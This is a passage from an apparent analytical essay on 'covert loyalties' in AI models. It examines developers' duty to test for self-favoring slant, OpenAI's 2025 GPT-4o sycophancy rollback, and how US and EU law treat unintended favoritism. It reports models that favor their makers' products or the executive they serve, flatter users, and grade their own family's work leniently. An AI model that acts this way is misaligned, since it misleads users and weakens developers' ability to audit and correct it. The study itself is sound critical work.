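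Most teams that miss a slant have probably never thought about it. The philosopher Gideon Rosen argues that people are blameworthy for acting from ignorance only if the ignorance goes back to a moment when they knew they were doing wrong. Such moments are rare, so his view excuses many people who act from ignorance. It excuses fewer developers now that published studies have found models that favor their makers, because a large developer that decides not to test for this has a good idea of what it might find.

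#### The duty to look

Whether a developer has a duty to look for slant depends on how much effort looking takes. In the earlier example of four equal headsets, an even-handed assistant would recommend each one 25% of the time. After 100 requests, with the order of the headsets shuffled, the standard error of the measured share (its typical random deviation) is about 4.3 percentage points, so a five-point tilt toward the company's own headset would be hard to distinguish from chance. After 1,000 requests, the standard error is about 1.4 points, and the same tilt stands out. Pinkowish's test of AI vendors used several times as many requests.

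When the models in *Loyalty Capture* favored the executive they reported to, their written rationales followed a pattern the paper calls "adopt, calculate, dismiss". Developers could also search their own test logs for similar reasoning, although a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that drove its choice.

No developer can check for every possible slant, so a duty to do so would be useless. But a developer knows in advance that the likely beneficiaries include itself, its owner, its largest investors and the businesses that pay to appear in its products. A duty to check only for slants that favor these parties would take little work to meet and would cover the cases in which the developer has the strongest reason not to look.

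Without such a duty, the first premise would give companies a reason not to test, as a definition that requires intent may also do. Holding developers responsible for what a reasonable test would have found would fix this.

### What OpenAI knew in April 2025

In the best-documented case of a developer removing a disposition it hadn't wanted, the disposition was flattery. The model flattered whoever was using it, so this wasn't a covert loyalty, but the developer published an account of what it knew and when, which is rare.

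OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company monitored use of the model for two days and had recognized the problem by Sunday. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

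The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that ChatGPT users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI had warnings before the release. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the tests required for a new version measured it. Some of the expert testers who try out each version by hand said that this one "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported flattery. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI released it and later called this "the wrong call". Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations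 and the user trial over the testers.

Before the release, OpenAI knew that something bothered people whose job was to notice such problems, but it did not know what was wrong. Discounting that warning was a lesser fault than keeping a known defect. OpenAI learned what the problem was on Sunday and acted that night. The failure-to-correct argument therefore doesn't apply to OpenAI in this case, because its third premise is false.

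The case is more useful for the second premise, because it shows how quickly a developer can make a fix. Changing the prompt took hours, and restoring the old version took about a day, even in a product with 500 million users a week. But OpenAI had an earlier version to restore, and if a slant comes from web text that every version has learned from, there is no version without it. The flattery was also embarrassing OpenAI in public, which put pressure on it to act. A slant that raises revenue without drawing complaints creates no such pressure, so OpenAI's speed is weak evidence of how quickly it, or any other developer, would fix a profitable one.

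### When a fix fails or does harm

The easiest fix is to add a sentence to the system prompt, but this often isn't enough. When Lehr and colleagues told models to be neutral, the share of answers that favored the models' own identity hardly changed. In *Loyalty Capture*, by contrast, a sentence that named the conflict of interest removed most of the effect. A developer that gives up after trying one general instruction has therefore made little effort to correct the slant.

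Further training goes deeper, but it can change more than the developer wants. In its constitution for Claude, a public statement of how its models should behave, Anthropic explains that training even narrow behaviors often broadly affects how the model understands itself. Its example is a rule to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional, which might teach Claude that it is the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. By the same reasoning, training the shopping assistant to stop promoting the house brand could teach it to hide its preferences, or to distrust the house brand even when that brand is the best choice.

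A developer may need months to remove a slant safely. That excuses the delay but not silence in the meantime, because the second premise requires only that the developer could remove the slant or disclose it, and telling shoppers that the assistant currently recommends the company's headphones too often takes little effort. OpenAI accepted something like this after the rollback. It admitted that it hadn't announced the update and had put too little in its release notes, and it promised to list known limitations even for small updates.

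If disclosure is so easy, a company might prefer to disclose the slant and never fix it. Agency law gives this some support. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that a human agent may not secretly profit from acting for someone, while an AI agent currently seems able to do so for the company behind it. The legal problem is mainly the secrecy, since a human agent may keep such a profit if the person they act for knows about it and agrees.

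People who know about a bias don't necessarily correct for it. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, participants estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who could see it better. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose this, they inflated their advice further, and the participants discounted it by too little. An AI model may not react as the advisers did, but shoppers would probably react like the participants. Shoppers also can't tell from a single recommendation whether the slant changed it.

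A notice that the assistant "may favor our products" is too vague to meet the company's responsibility for a slant it knows about. A notice that said how strongly the assistant favors them and named a comparable rival would be much better. Even so, disclosure works best as a stopgap or where users can easily switch to another assistant, which they can't do if their employer or local government chose it.

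### What developers promise and what they measure

Two large developers have said publicly that their models should not favor them. Such a promise strengthens the case against a developer that later keeps a slant in its own favor, because the developer can't claim it thought the favoritism was a harmless feature.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, forbids them to pursue "revenue or upsell for OpenAI" or for other providers of language models. The rule has the highest level of authority, so neither users nor businesses that build on the model can override it. In the document's example, a ChatGPT user on the free plan has little money and is curious about upgrading. A good answer compares the plans and mentions that the free one may be enough, while a bad one says that the user should definitely upgrade. A shop may still tell its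 assistant to steer customers toward the shop's own goods.

This wording dates from October 2025. OpenAI revised the document on 18 August 2026, and the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern matters such as teenagers and questions with false premises. They don't mention revenue, so the rule is probably still in force.

OpenAI describes the rule as a commitment about its *intentions*, which are to optimize answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. It also promises never to use system messages in its own products to "intentionally compromise objectivity". An unintended slant breaks neither promise. OpenAI says separately that when training inadvertently teaches a model to violate the document, the company treats this as "a serious bug" and adjusts either the behavior or the document. If the violation were self-favoring, changing the document would mean permitting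 it, though everyone could see the change.

Anthropic's constitution, which the company calls the final authority on how Claude should behave, asks Claude to be careful about legal, financial and reputational harm that Claude's actions would cause the company. Beyond that, Anthropic does not want Claude to "privilege Anthropic's interests" when deciding how to help people, and warns that doing so could itself harm the company. The two requests can be hard to separate in practice. A model that has learned to be careful about Anthropic's reputation might judge the company too leniently, without anyone intending it, when a user asks for a frank comparison with its rivals.

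Measurement lags behind these promises. Anthropic's system cards, which report on the testing of its models, include a test of self-preference, meaning whether a Claude model rates a transcript more highly when told that Claude wrote it. Anthropic uses Claude models to evaluate other Claude models, and in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi asks how anyone could trust such an evaluation. hugobowne's *Section 4b*, which summarizes part of the 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a bias below 0.2 points on a 10-point scale for that model and for Opus 4.6. It reports measurable favoritism in the older Haiku 4.5, with Sonnet 4.6 in between.

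A good result on this test is weak evidence about favoritism toward products. In Free Systems' tests, Opus 4.6 showed no meaningful favoritism when it graded code inside Claude Code, but it still favored Anthropic's software kit. Anthropic's system cards measure favoritism in grading, and outsiders found the favoritism toward products. The July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 reports "bias and integrity" results comparable to those of Opus 4.8, but that category may not include product recommendations.

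In March 2026, OpenAI published a set of test scenarios meant to cover as much of the *Model Spec* as possible with a small number of examples. These tests might detect a model that pushes the paid plan on everyone, but they would miss a slant of a few percentage points because they include too few examples, just as 100 requests are too few to detect a slanted headset recommendation.

### A purpose that nobody planned

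If managers leave a slant in place because it raises sales, it seems to acquire a purpose, although nobody designed it to do anything. Philosophers of biology explain how this can happen with selected-effects accounts of function, which don't require a designer. In his 1973 paper "Functions", Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, so pumping is the heart's function and the thumping noise it makes is a by-product. Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) tied function to a history of copying. On this account, today's hearts are for pumping because earlier hearts pumped, which helped their owners survive and pass hearts on.

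Neither Wright nor Millikan applied these accounts to a slanted assistant; that application is new here. Suppose the headphone company's engineers train several candidate assistants each month, and by chance the candidates differ slightly in how often they recommend the house brand. The company releases whichever one earns the most in a trial and trains the next month's candidates from it. If each winner recommends the house brand three percentage points more often than the one before, the share rises from 25% to 43% in six months. This can happen without anyone looking at what the assistant recommends. The slant is there because it raises revenue, so on Wright's account, and arguably on Millikan's, raising revenue is the slant's function.

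The slant might also merely accompany the trait that makes shoppers spend more. Elliott Sober's *The Nature of Selection* (1984) describes a toy that sorts balls by letting them drop through smaller and smaller holes. If the smallest balls are all green, only green balls reach the bottom, but they get there because they are small. Perhaps the most slanted candidate is also the most accurate, and shoppers spend more because they like accurate answers. The company could test this by removing the slant from the winning candidate and repeating the trial. If the candidate earned just as much, the slant would have had no function.

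Christopher Boorse raised a difficulty for Wright's account of function in 1976. A hose in a laboratory springs a leak, and the escaping gas knocks out the scientist before he can repair it. The leak persists because it knocked him out, but nobody thinks that is its function. Similarly, a slant might survive because the assistant's glowing reports about the company persuade executives that nothing needs testing. Millikan's requirement of copying excludes the leak, since no earlier leak produced it. But it may also exclude a slant that managers knowingly leave in a single model without training a successor.

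Justin Garson's 2017 version of the theory handles that case better. In his version, a thing can gain a function by outlasting its competitors because of what it does, even if nothing copies it. A slant would then gain a function if the company had a corrected model ready but kept the slanted one for its revenue. A slant that the company hadn't got around to fixing would not, because it hadn't outlasted any alternative.

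If the extension works, it covers cases between deliberate loyalty and mere accident. An assistant in such a case serves the company's revenue by more than coincidence, even if nobody at the company wanted it to favor anyone. This helps more with classifying the slant than with assigning responsibility, because having a function doesn't make anything blameworthy. Blame would have to fall on the people who chose the rule for deciding which version to release. A company that releases whichever version earns most without asking why has built a process likely to produce favoritism.

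OpenAI's release of a new GPT-4o in April 2025 fits this pattern in some ways. The company released the model partly because users in its trial liked it, and flattery may have been one of the things they liked.

### Four dates

The views differ most clearly in a case with specific dates. Suppose the headphone company releases its assistant on 3 March. The assistant makes 10,000 recommendations a day, so with a tilt of five percentage points it recommends the house brand to 500 shoppers a day who would otherwise have been recommended something else. On 14 April an engineer runs 1,000 shuffled requests, finds the tilt and reports it. On 2 May the managers postpone the fix until the following year because the quarter's sales look good, and they tell nobody outside the company. On 20 September a newspaper publishes the engineer's results.

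| View of responsibility | 3 March: release | 14 April: internal finding | 2 May: fix deferred | 20 September: newspaper report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent at the origin | Nothing to answer for | Still nothing | Still nothing, because nobody planted the slant | Nothing for the slant; lying about it would be a separate wrong |
| Duty to look | At fault if a reasonable test would have found the tilt | The company has looked, six weeks late | The early fault remains | The early fault remains |
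| Knowledge after discovery | Nothing yet | Answers for each slanted recommendation from now on | The same | Answers for everything since 14 April |
| Failure to correct | Nothing yet | Has a reasonable time to repair or disclose | Answers from now on as if it had planted the slant | Answers for everything since 2 May, and for what follows if the slant stays |

Under a duty to look for the slant, the company is answerable by 20 September for all 201 days since the release, or 100,500 affected shoppers. If responsibility begins with knowledge, the company is answerable for the 159 days since the engineer's report, or 79,500 shoppers. If it begins with the failure to correct, the period is 141 days, or 70,500 shoppers. If responsibility requires intent, the company is answerable for none. Ratification, if it applied, would also cover all 100,500 shoppers, because it reaches back to the release.

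The 18 days between the report and the deferral make little difference here, but the delay would matter if an honest repair took a year. On the knowledge view, a company that announced the slant on 15 April and worked on it until the following spring would still be responsible for the slant's effect on every shopper, just like a company that hid it. The failure-to-correct view treats the two companies differently, which seems right. It also gives managers a reason to welcome an engineer's test for slant.

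The managers' motive on 2 May also matters. If they had deferred the fix because every engineer was busy with a security problem, they would still have known about the slant and could still have put a notice on the website, so their failure to disclose it would be the same. But raising revenue would not be the reason the slant remained, so the slant would have gained no function, and there would be less reason to suspect the company's other products.

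Most shoppers won't have read the newspaper article, so the slant is still hidden from them, and the company can hardly rely on a disclosure it tried to prevent.

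## How the law treats favoritism without proof of intent

A shopper who wanted to sue the headphone company would need a rule that covers what it did, and the available rules differ in how much she would have to prove about anyone's state of mind. Some require purpose, others knowledge or a lack of care, and several depend only on what happened. Legislators wrote almost none of these rules with covert loyalties in mind, so they usually cover a slanted chatbot only in part.

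### What the US government buys

The American rule closest to the subject depends on intent. Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, restricts which language models federal agencies may buy. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), sets out two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires truthful answers to factual questions. "Ideological neutrality" includes the sentence "Developers shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments into an LLM's outputs", with an exception for judgments that the user asked for or can readily see.

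A developer violates that sentence only if it put the judgment there on purpose and users can't see it, which is close to how Kwon and co-authors define a secret loyalty. But the order concerns ideology, so it would not cover the headphone assistant even if an agency bought one. Grok 4's tendency to consult Musk's posts fits better, and xAI sells Grok to federal agencies. If nobody planned that tendency, as xAI maintains, the ban on intentional encoding doesn't cover it.

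The rest of the order depends less on intent. The neutrality principle also requires that models not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas", and a model that drifted to one side because of its raters could arguably break that requirement even if its developer didn't plan it. The order's leading example is also hard to call intentional. It describes an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings, evidently Google's Gemini in February 2024. Google explained that it had tuned the model to show a range of people and had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. Google intended the tuning but not those images, so whether it "intentionally encoded" anything depends on whether we ask about the tuning or the images.

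White House budget director Vought (2025) issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* that December to tell agencies how to apply the order. His memo keeps the word "intentionally" but ties the heaviest consequence to how a vendor responds to a problem. Agencies must write contracts that support termination when a vendor "refuses to take corrective action in identified cases of noncompliance". The order had already given vendors a reasonable period to fix a breach before they owe the cost of removing the model. So a vendor that fixes a slant will probably keep its contract whatever its motives were. This resembles the failure-to-correct view of responsibility, except that a slant nobody intended may not count as noncompliance.

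Vought also requires agencies to give their staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles, although staff can see only the outputs, not the intentions behind them. Agencies that want more assurance can ask vendors to disclose bias test results and any changes they made to comply with a foreign government's rules, such as a Chinese developer's adjustments to satisfy Beijing. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it.

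Individual agencies have gone further. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers, repeats the intent wording but separately defines algorithmic bias as "systematic prejudice or unfairness in AI outcomes", which does not require intent. Systems must pass validation tests that cover bias before the department uses them. A model could therefore fail these tests even if its developer did not intentionally encode any bias.

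The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the federal government, moved away from intent in 2026. In March, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft contract clause, proposed to bar contractors from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments, this time with no exception for judgments that users can see. It would also have let the government request documents on a model's known biases, including "commercial, political, or personal considerations, advertising, endorsements". Such requests would have covered a model's favoritism toward its maker's products, which the executive order leaves out, and would have depended on what the contractor knew.

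According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), a June draft would have barred contractors from introducing ideological bias through routes such as training data, fine-tuning and system prompts. GSA then dropped the ban. The final clause, as quoted in FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, requires "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritize accuracy and objectivity. This is a standard of care, so a contractor that intended no slant could still violate it by never testing its model. A careful contractor whose model is slanted anyway probably meets the standard.

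Under GSA's AI contract clause, a contractor has seven days to report a material change that materially increases bias. It must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours of obtaining "actual knowledge" of it, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. A contractor could therefore avoid the 72-hour deadline by not looking for violations. However, the government reserves the right to test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend their use at any time, regardless of anyone's intent.

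The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. Formal rulemaking will follow, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, so the wording may change again. No court seems to have ruled on what it means to "intentionally encode" a judgment in a model.

### Two tests for discrimination

American employment law has two rules for the same conduct, one based on intent and one based on effects. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. A worker who claims "disparate treatment" has to show that the employer acted for one of those reasons.

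Under the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, knowing that a law will disadvantage a group does not by itself amount to a discriminatory purpose. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that gave veterans priority for state jobs. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men, so legislators almost certainly knew the law would disadvantage women. The Court upheld it because they had acted "in spite of" that effect, not "because of" it, which is roughly the Model Penal Code's distinction between knowledge and purpose. The Court also referred to a decision-maker who "selected or reaffirmed" a course of action, so a discriminatory purpose can form after the original decision. An employer that discovers its hiring software marks women down, and keeps it for that reason, has a discriminatory purpose even though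 it bought the software innocently.

A kind motive does not excuse an employer's openly discriminatory policy. In *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), a battery maker had barred fertile women from jobs that exposed them to lead, to protect future children. The Court held that this was disparate treatment because the policy openly treated women differently. A similar rule would not excuse the colleague who made the assistant recommend the house brand to protect people's hearing. Plaintiffs don't need a confession either, because a jury may infer a discriminatory purpose if the employer's stated reason for a decision turns out to be false.

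The rule that an employment requirement can be illegal because of its effects, even without discriminatory intent, comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs, which excluded far more Black applicants than white ones. White employees without diplomas were already doing the same jobs well. The lower courts had found no discriminatory purpose, but the Supreme Court ruled for the workers because "good intent or absence of discriminatory intent does not redeem" requirements that have this effect and are unrelated to the work. Congress wrote this "disparate impact" rule into Title VII in 1991. The employer can win by showing that the requirement is job-related and consistent with business necessity, unless the worker shows that the employer refused a less harmful alternative.

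Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing the disparate-impact rule. In April 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs them to deprioritize enforcing it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission moved to close its pending disparate-impact charges that September, and in December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact regulations for recipients of federal money. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII themselves.

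In one such lawsuit, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, says employers that use Workday's hiring software rejected him more than 100 times. In July 2024 a federal judge in California, in *Mobley v. Workday*, let his disparate-impact claims, which don't require proof of intent, proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. She dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged enough to suggest that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action for other applicants over 40. Neither ruling decided whether the software is biased.

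Most covert loyalties fall outside both tests because they favor a company or a politician, not a race or a religion. A hiring assistant that prefers candidates who like its maker's chatbot, as GPT-4o did slightly, would matter under them only if liking the chatbot correlated with something like age or sex. An employer that screened applicants with a model as biased against Falun Gong as DeepSeek-R1 would be at greater legal risk, since Title VII protects religion.

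### Manipulating and misleading users

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, covers manipulation more directly. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behavior. The ban applies only if the technique impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

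The words "purposefully" and "effect" conflict, since only the first implies intent. The Act's preamble partly resolves this by explaining that the provider need not intend the harm. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 also accept that a system can use manipulative techniques without anyone intending it to, for instance because it learned them from training data or human feedback. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read "purposefully" more strictly.

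The harm requirement is the bigger obstacle for a claim about headphones, because paying somewhat too much for them is hardly significant harm. The politician model, which encourages extreme acts, would very plausibly fall under the ban if someone released it in Europe. The payday loan promotions that Wu and colleagues elicited from most models might too. Article 5 separately prohibits exploiting people's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". This prohibition also has an objective-or-effect test, but it does not include the word "purposefully".

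The Commission's guidelines do not automatically treat bias from training data as exploitative when it happens to affect poorer people. That changes if the provider knows of the problem, can foresee significant harm and still doesn't correct it. So even under a rule based on effects, the provider's knowledge of the bias can decide a borderline case. No authority seems to have applied Article 5 to a slanted chatbot yet.

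In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" under Section 5 of the FTC Act. Its 1983 policy statement on deception covers any representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers who interpret it reasonably, on a point that matters to their choices. Courts have long held that the FTC need not prove an intent to deceive, so a company that makes a misleading claim violates the Act even if it sincerely believes the claim.

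Whether an unintended slant is deceptive depends largely on what the company has told people. If the headphone maker advertises that its assistant finds "the best pair for you, whatever the brand", the slant makes that claim misleading from the first day, even though nobody knows about the slant. If the company promises nothing, the FTC would have to argue that its silence misled shoppers, and a reasonable shopper probably expects a manufacturer's assistant to favor the manufacturer's products. A general-purpose chatbot creates no such expectation. OpenAI's public rule against pursuing revenue in answers might also count as a representation, but only about the company's intentions, so an unintended slant would not make it misleading.

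The nearest precedent involves LendEDU, a website that ranked financial products. It called its student loan rankings objective while, according to the FTC, selling places in them, and in 2020 it settled with the agency for $350,000. LendEDU's favoritism was deliberate, but the FTC's theory didn't depend on intent. The same rankings could have misled borrowers if they had come from a model with an unintended bias.

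### When the favored company runs the platform

Competition law applies to a developer that favors itself only if the developer has enough market power. In June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion because its search engine displayed Google's own comparison shopping service prominently and in a richer format, while its algorithms tended to push rival services down the results. The Court of Justice upheld the decision in September 2024.

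Article 102 of the EU's founding treaty prohibits companies from abusing a dominant position. EU lawyers call abuse an objective concept, meaning the Commission doesn't have to prove that a company intended to exclude its rivals, though evidence of such a plan can support its case. But the Court of Justice held in *Google Shopping* that a dominant company doesn't automatically commit an abuse by treating its own products better than a competitor's. It depends on the circumstances, which in Google's case included the enormous traffic its search engine controls and the difficulty of replacing that traffic.

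The headphone company has no such position. A dominant search engine would be a better candidate if it answered with a model like Gemini 2.5 Flash, which tilts toward Google's services. The Commission would still have to show effects on competition. The company could argue that its model learned the preference from the web, but that should not defeat a finding of abuse, because abuse doesn't require intent.

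Since March 2024, Article 6(5) of the EU's Digital Markets Act (Regulation 2022/1925) has forbidden the largest platforms, which the Act calls gatekeepers, to rank their own products and services more favorably than similar ones from third parties. The wording doesn't require intent or proof that anyone lost business. The Act's definition of ranking covers search engines and virtual assistants, even where they present only one result. This suits chatbots, which often give one recommendation. But the rule applies only to services that the European Commission has designated, and the Act's list of covered services has no separate category for chatbots. In March 2025 the Commission told Google's parent company, Alphabet, that in its preliminary view Google Search still favored Google's own services.

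American regulators tried something similar for the airline reservation systems that listed their owners' flights first. A 1984 federal rule, in force until 2004, forbade the systems to order flights by any factor "directly or indirectly relating to carrier identity". Such a rule would work well against bias triggered by a brand name, because it covers the factors that affect the ranking, regardless of intent. It would do less about the preference for single-airline trips, which did not refer to a carrier's name.

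### The honest trustee

The oldest and strictest rule against unintended favoritism applies to fiduciaries, people such as trustees and agents who have undertaken to act for someone else. Fiduciaries may not profit from their position without that person's informed consent, even if they act honestly.

*Boardman v Phipps* (1966) is the standard example of liability without bad faith. Tom Boardman was the solicitor to a family trust that owned 8,000 of the 30,000 shares in a struggling textile company. He thought the company could do much better under new management, but the trust couldn't readily buy more shares. So Boardman and one of the beneficiaries, Tom Phipps, bought most of the rest with their own money, relying partly on information they had obtained while representing the trust. They reorganized the company, and the trust made about £47,000 and the two men about £75,000. By three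 votes to two, the House of Lords made the men hand over their profit because they had not obtained the trust's fully informed consent, although nobody doubted their good faith.

The law is this strict because nobody, including the trustee, can reliably tell whether self-interest swayed a trustee. In *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963), the US Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to investment advisers, who must disclose conflicts that might incline them "consciously or unconsciously" to give advice that isn't disinterested. Judges have long faced a version of the problem auditors have in detecting covert loyalties, and they dealt with it by making intent irrelevant. The UK Supreme Court declined to relax the rule in *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners* in March 2025.

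If the rule applied to the headphone company, the undisclosed profit would break it even if every recommendation were fair. But the company hasn't undertaken to put shoppers first. In *Hopcraft v Close Brothers* (August 2025), the UK Supreme Court considered car dealers who arranged loans for their customers and received commission from the lenders without properly disclosing it. The Court held that the dealers were not fiduciaries, because customers knew they were sellers with their own interests. One customer, whose dealer's commission came to 55% of the total charge for credit, still won under a consumer credit statute that covers unfair relationships.

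A shop's AI assistant looks more like a car dealer than a trustee. An AI system that manages someone's pension would be closer to a trustee, and the firm that operates it may be a fiduciary under existing law. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed requiring brokers and investment advisers to eliminate conflicts in which their predictive technology put the firm's interests ahead of investors', or to neutralize the effect of those conflicts. The rule would have applied whether or not the firm intended to favor itself, and firms objected that it covered far too much ordinary software. The agency withdrew the proposal in June 2025. No court seems to have treated a general-purpose chatbot's developer as its users' fiduciary.

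### Insiders who don't know what they are doing

Security policy also covers unintended harm. In 2012, the US National Insider Threat Task Force defined insider threat as the threat that an insider will use authorized access, "wittingly or unwittingly, to do harm to the security of the United States" (quoted in Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026, *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*). Other official definitions, including one from the US cybersecurity agency, also cover harm caused by carelessness or mistakes.

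The definition applies to an AI system only if the system can be an insider. Pistillo and colleagues found that most official frameworks refer to "a person" or to personnel, and they recommend that the government extend its monitoring programs to AI models. Today the unwitting insider would more likely be the human who relies on the model. For example, an engineer at a power agency could unknowingly do harm by copying code from a model that writes less secure programs when the prompt mentions Tibet.

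Insider threat programs can use such a broad definition because their job is to notice problems early. To charge the engineer under the Espionage Act for exposing defense secrets, prosecutors would have to prove at least gross negligence. The insider threat definition also requires harm to national security but no beneficiary, so it would include many slants that favor nobody and leave out nearly all commercial ones.

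### Defects that stay in the product

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, comes closest to a rule on failure to correct. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers older products. The new directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

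Under the old directive, a manufacturer could usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. The new directive removes that defense when the defect comes from something still within the manufacturer's control, including a software update or the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A chatbot's developer runs the model on its own servers, so it has that control for as long as the service lasts.

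Under the directive, manufacturers can defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under their control, though member states may restrict this defense. What the company itself knew is irrelevant, so a developer that canceled its tests gets no benefit from its ignorance if a competent test would have found the problem. Because the developer may hold most of the records, a court can order it to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume the product defective if it refuses.

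However, the directive's limits on damage exclude the harm that most covert loyalties cause. Victims can recover for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and lost or corrupted data that they don't use for work. They can't recover purely financial losses, so a shopper who paid too much for poor headphones gets nothing. A patient might recover for an injury, though, if a mental health chatbot steered them toward an unsuitable drug because its operator had prompted it to promote that drug.

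It is unsettled whether such a patient could claim for harm caused by a software recommendation. In *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), a newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. The Court of Justice held that inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's preamble likewise excludes information from the definition of a product. A developer will probably argue that a recommendation is only information, and the patient will answer that the defect is in the software that produced it. No court has had to decide between these arguments, because the directive hasn't started to apply.

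### What proof of intent still changes

Most of these rules can apply to a slant nobody intended, but state of mind still matters in deciding the consequences.

| Rule | What intent, knowledge or carelessness changes |
|---|---|
| Title VII | Compensatory and punitive damages are available only for intentional discrimination; victims of disparate impact can get back pay and an order to stop |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Authorities consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent when they set the fine, which can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
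| FTC Act, deception | After a final order, courts can grant refunds if a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent |
| EU competition law and Digital Markets Act | The Commission can fine a company for a substantive breach only if it acted intentionally or negligently |
| Fiduciary duty | An honest fiduciary gives up the profit but may receive payment for the work, as Boardman did |
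| Product Liability Directive | Nothing; the compensation is the same |

The pattern makes sense because a fine or punitive damages imply blame, while an order to stop does not. The condition for EU fines is easier to meet than it sounds, because a company acts at least negligently if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was anticompetitive, even if it did not know it was breaking the law.

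By contrast, disparate treatment and the main sentence of Executive Order 14319 both require intent for a breach. For ideology, there is a practical reason to require it, because an effects rule would make officials decide what a neutral answer is. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, raises this concern about GSA's new clause. She fears that officials could use the phrase "unsolicited ideological content" to turn away vendors whose models produce content they dislike. Requiring intent makes the rule hard to enforce, but it also limits how officials can use it.

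If the headphone company had advertised impartial advice, the FTC could have sought an order against it from the day of the release, even though nobody knew about the slant yet. Refunds would have been much harder to win for sales in those first weeks than for sales after 2 May, by which time the managers had read the engineer's report and decided to wait.
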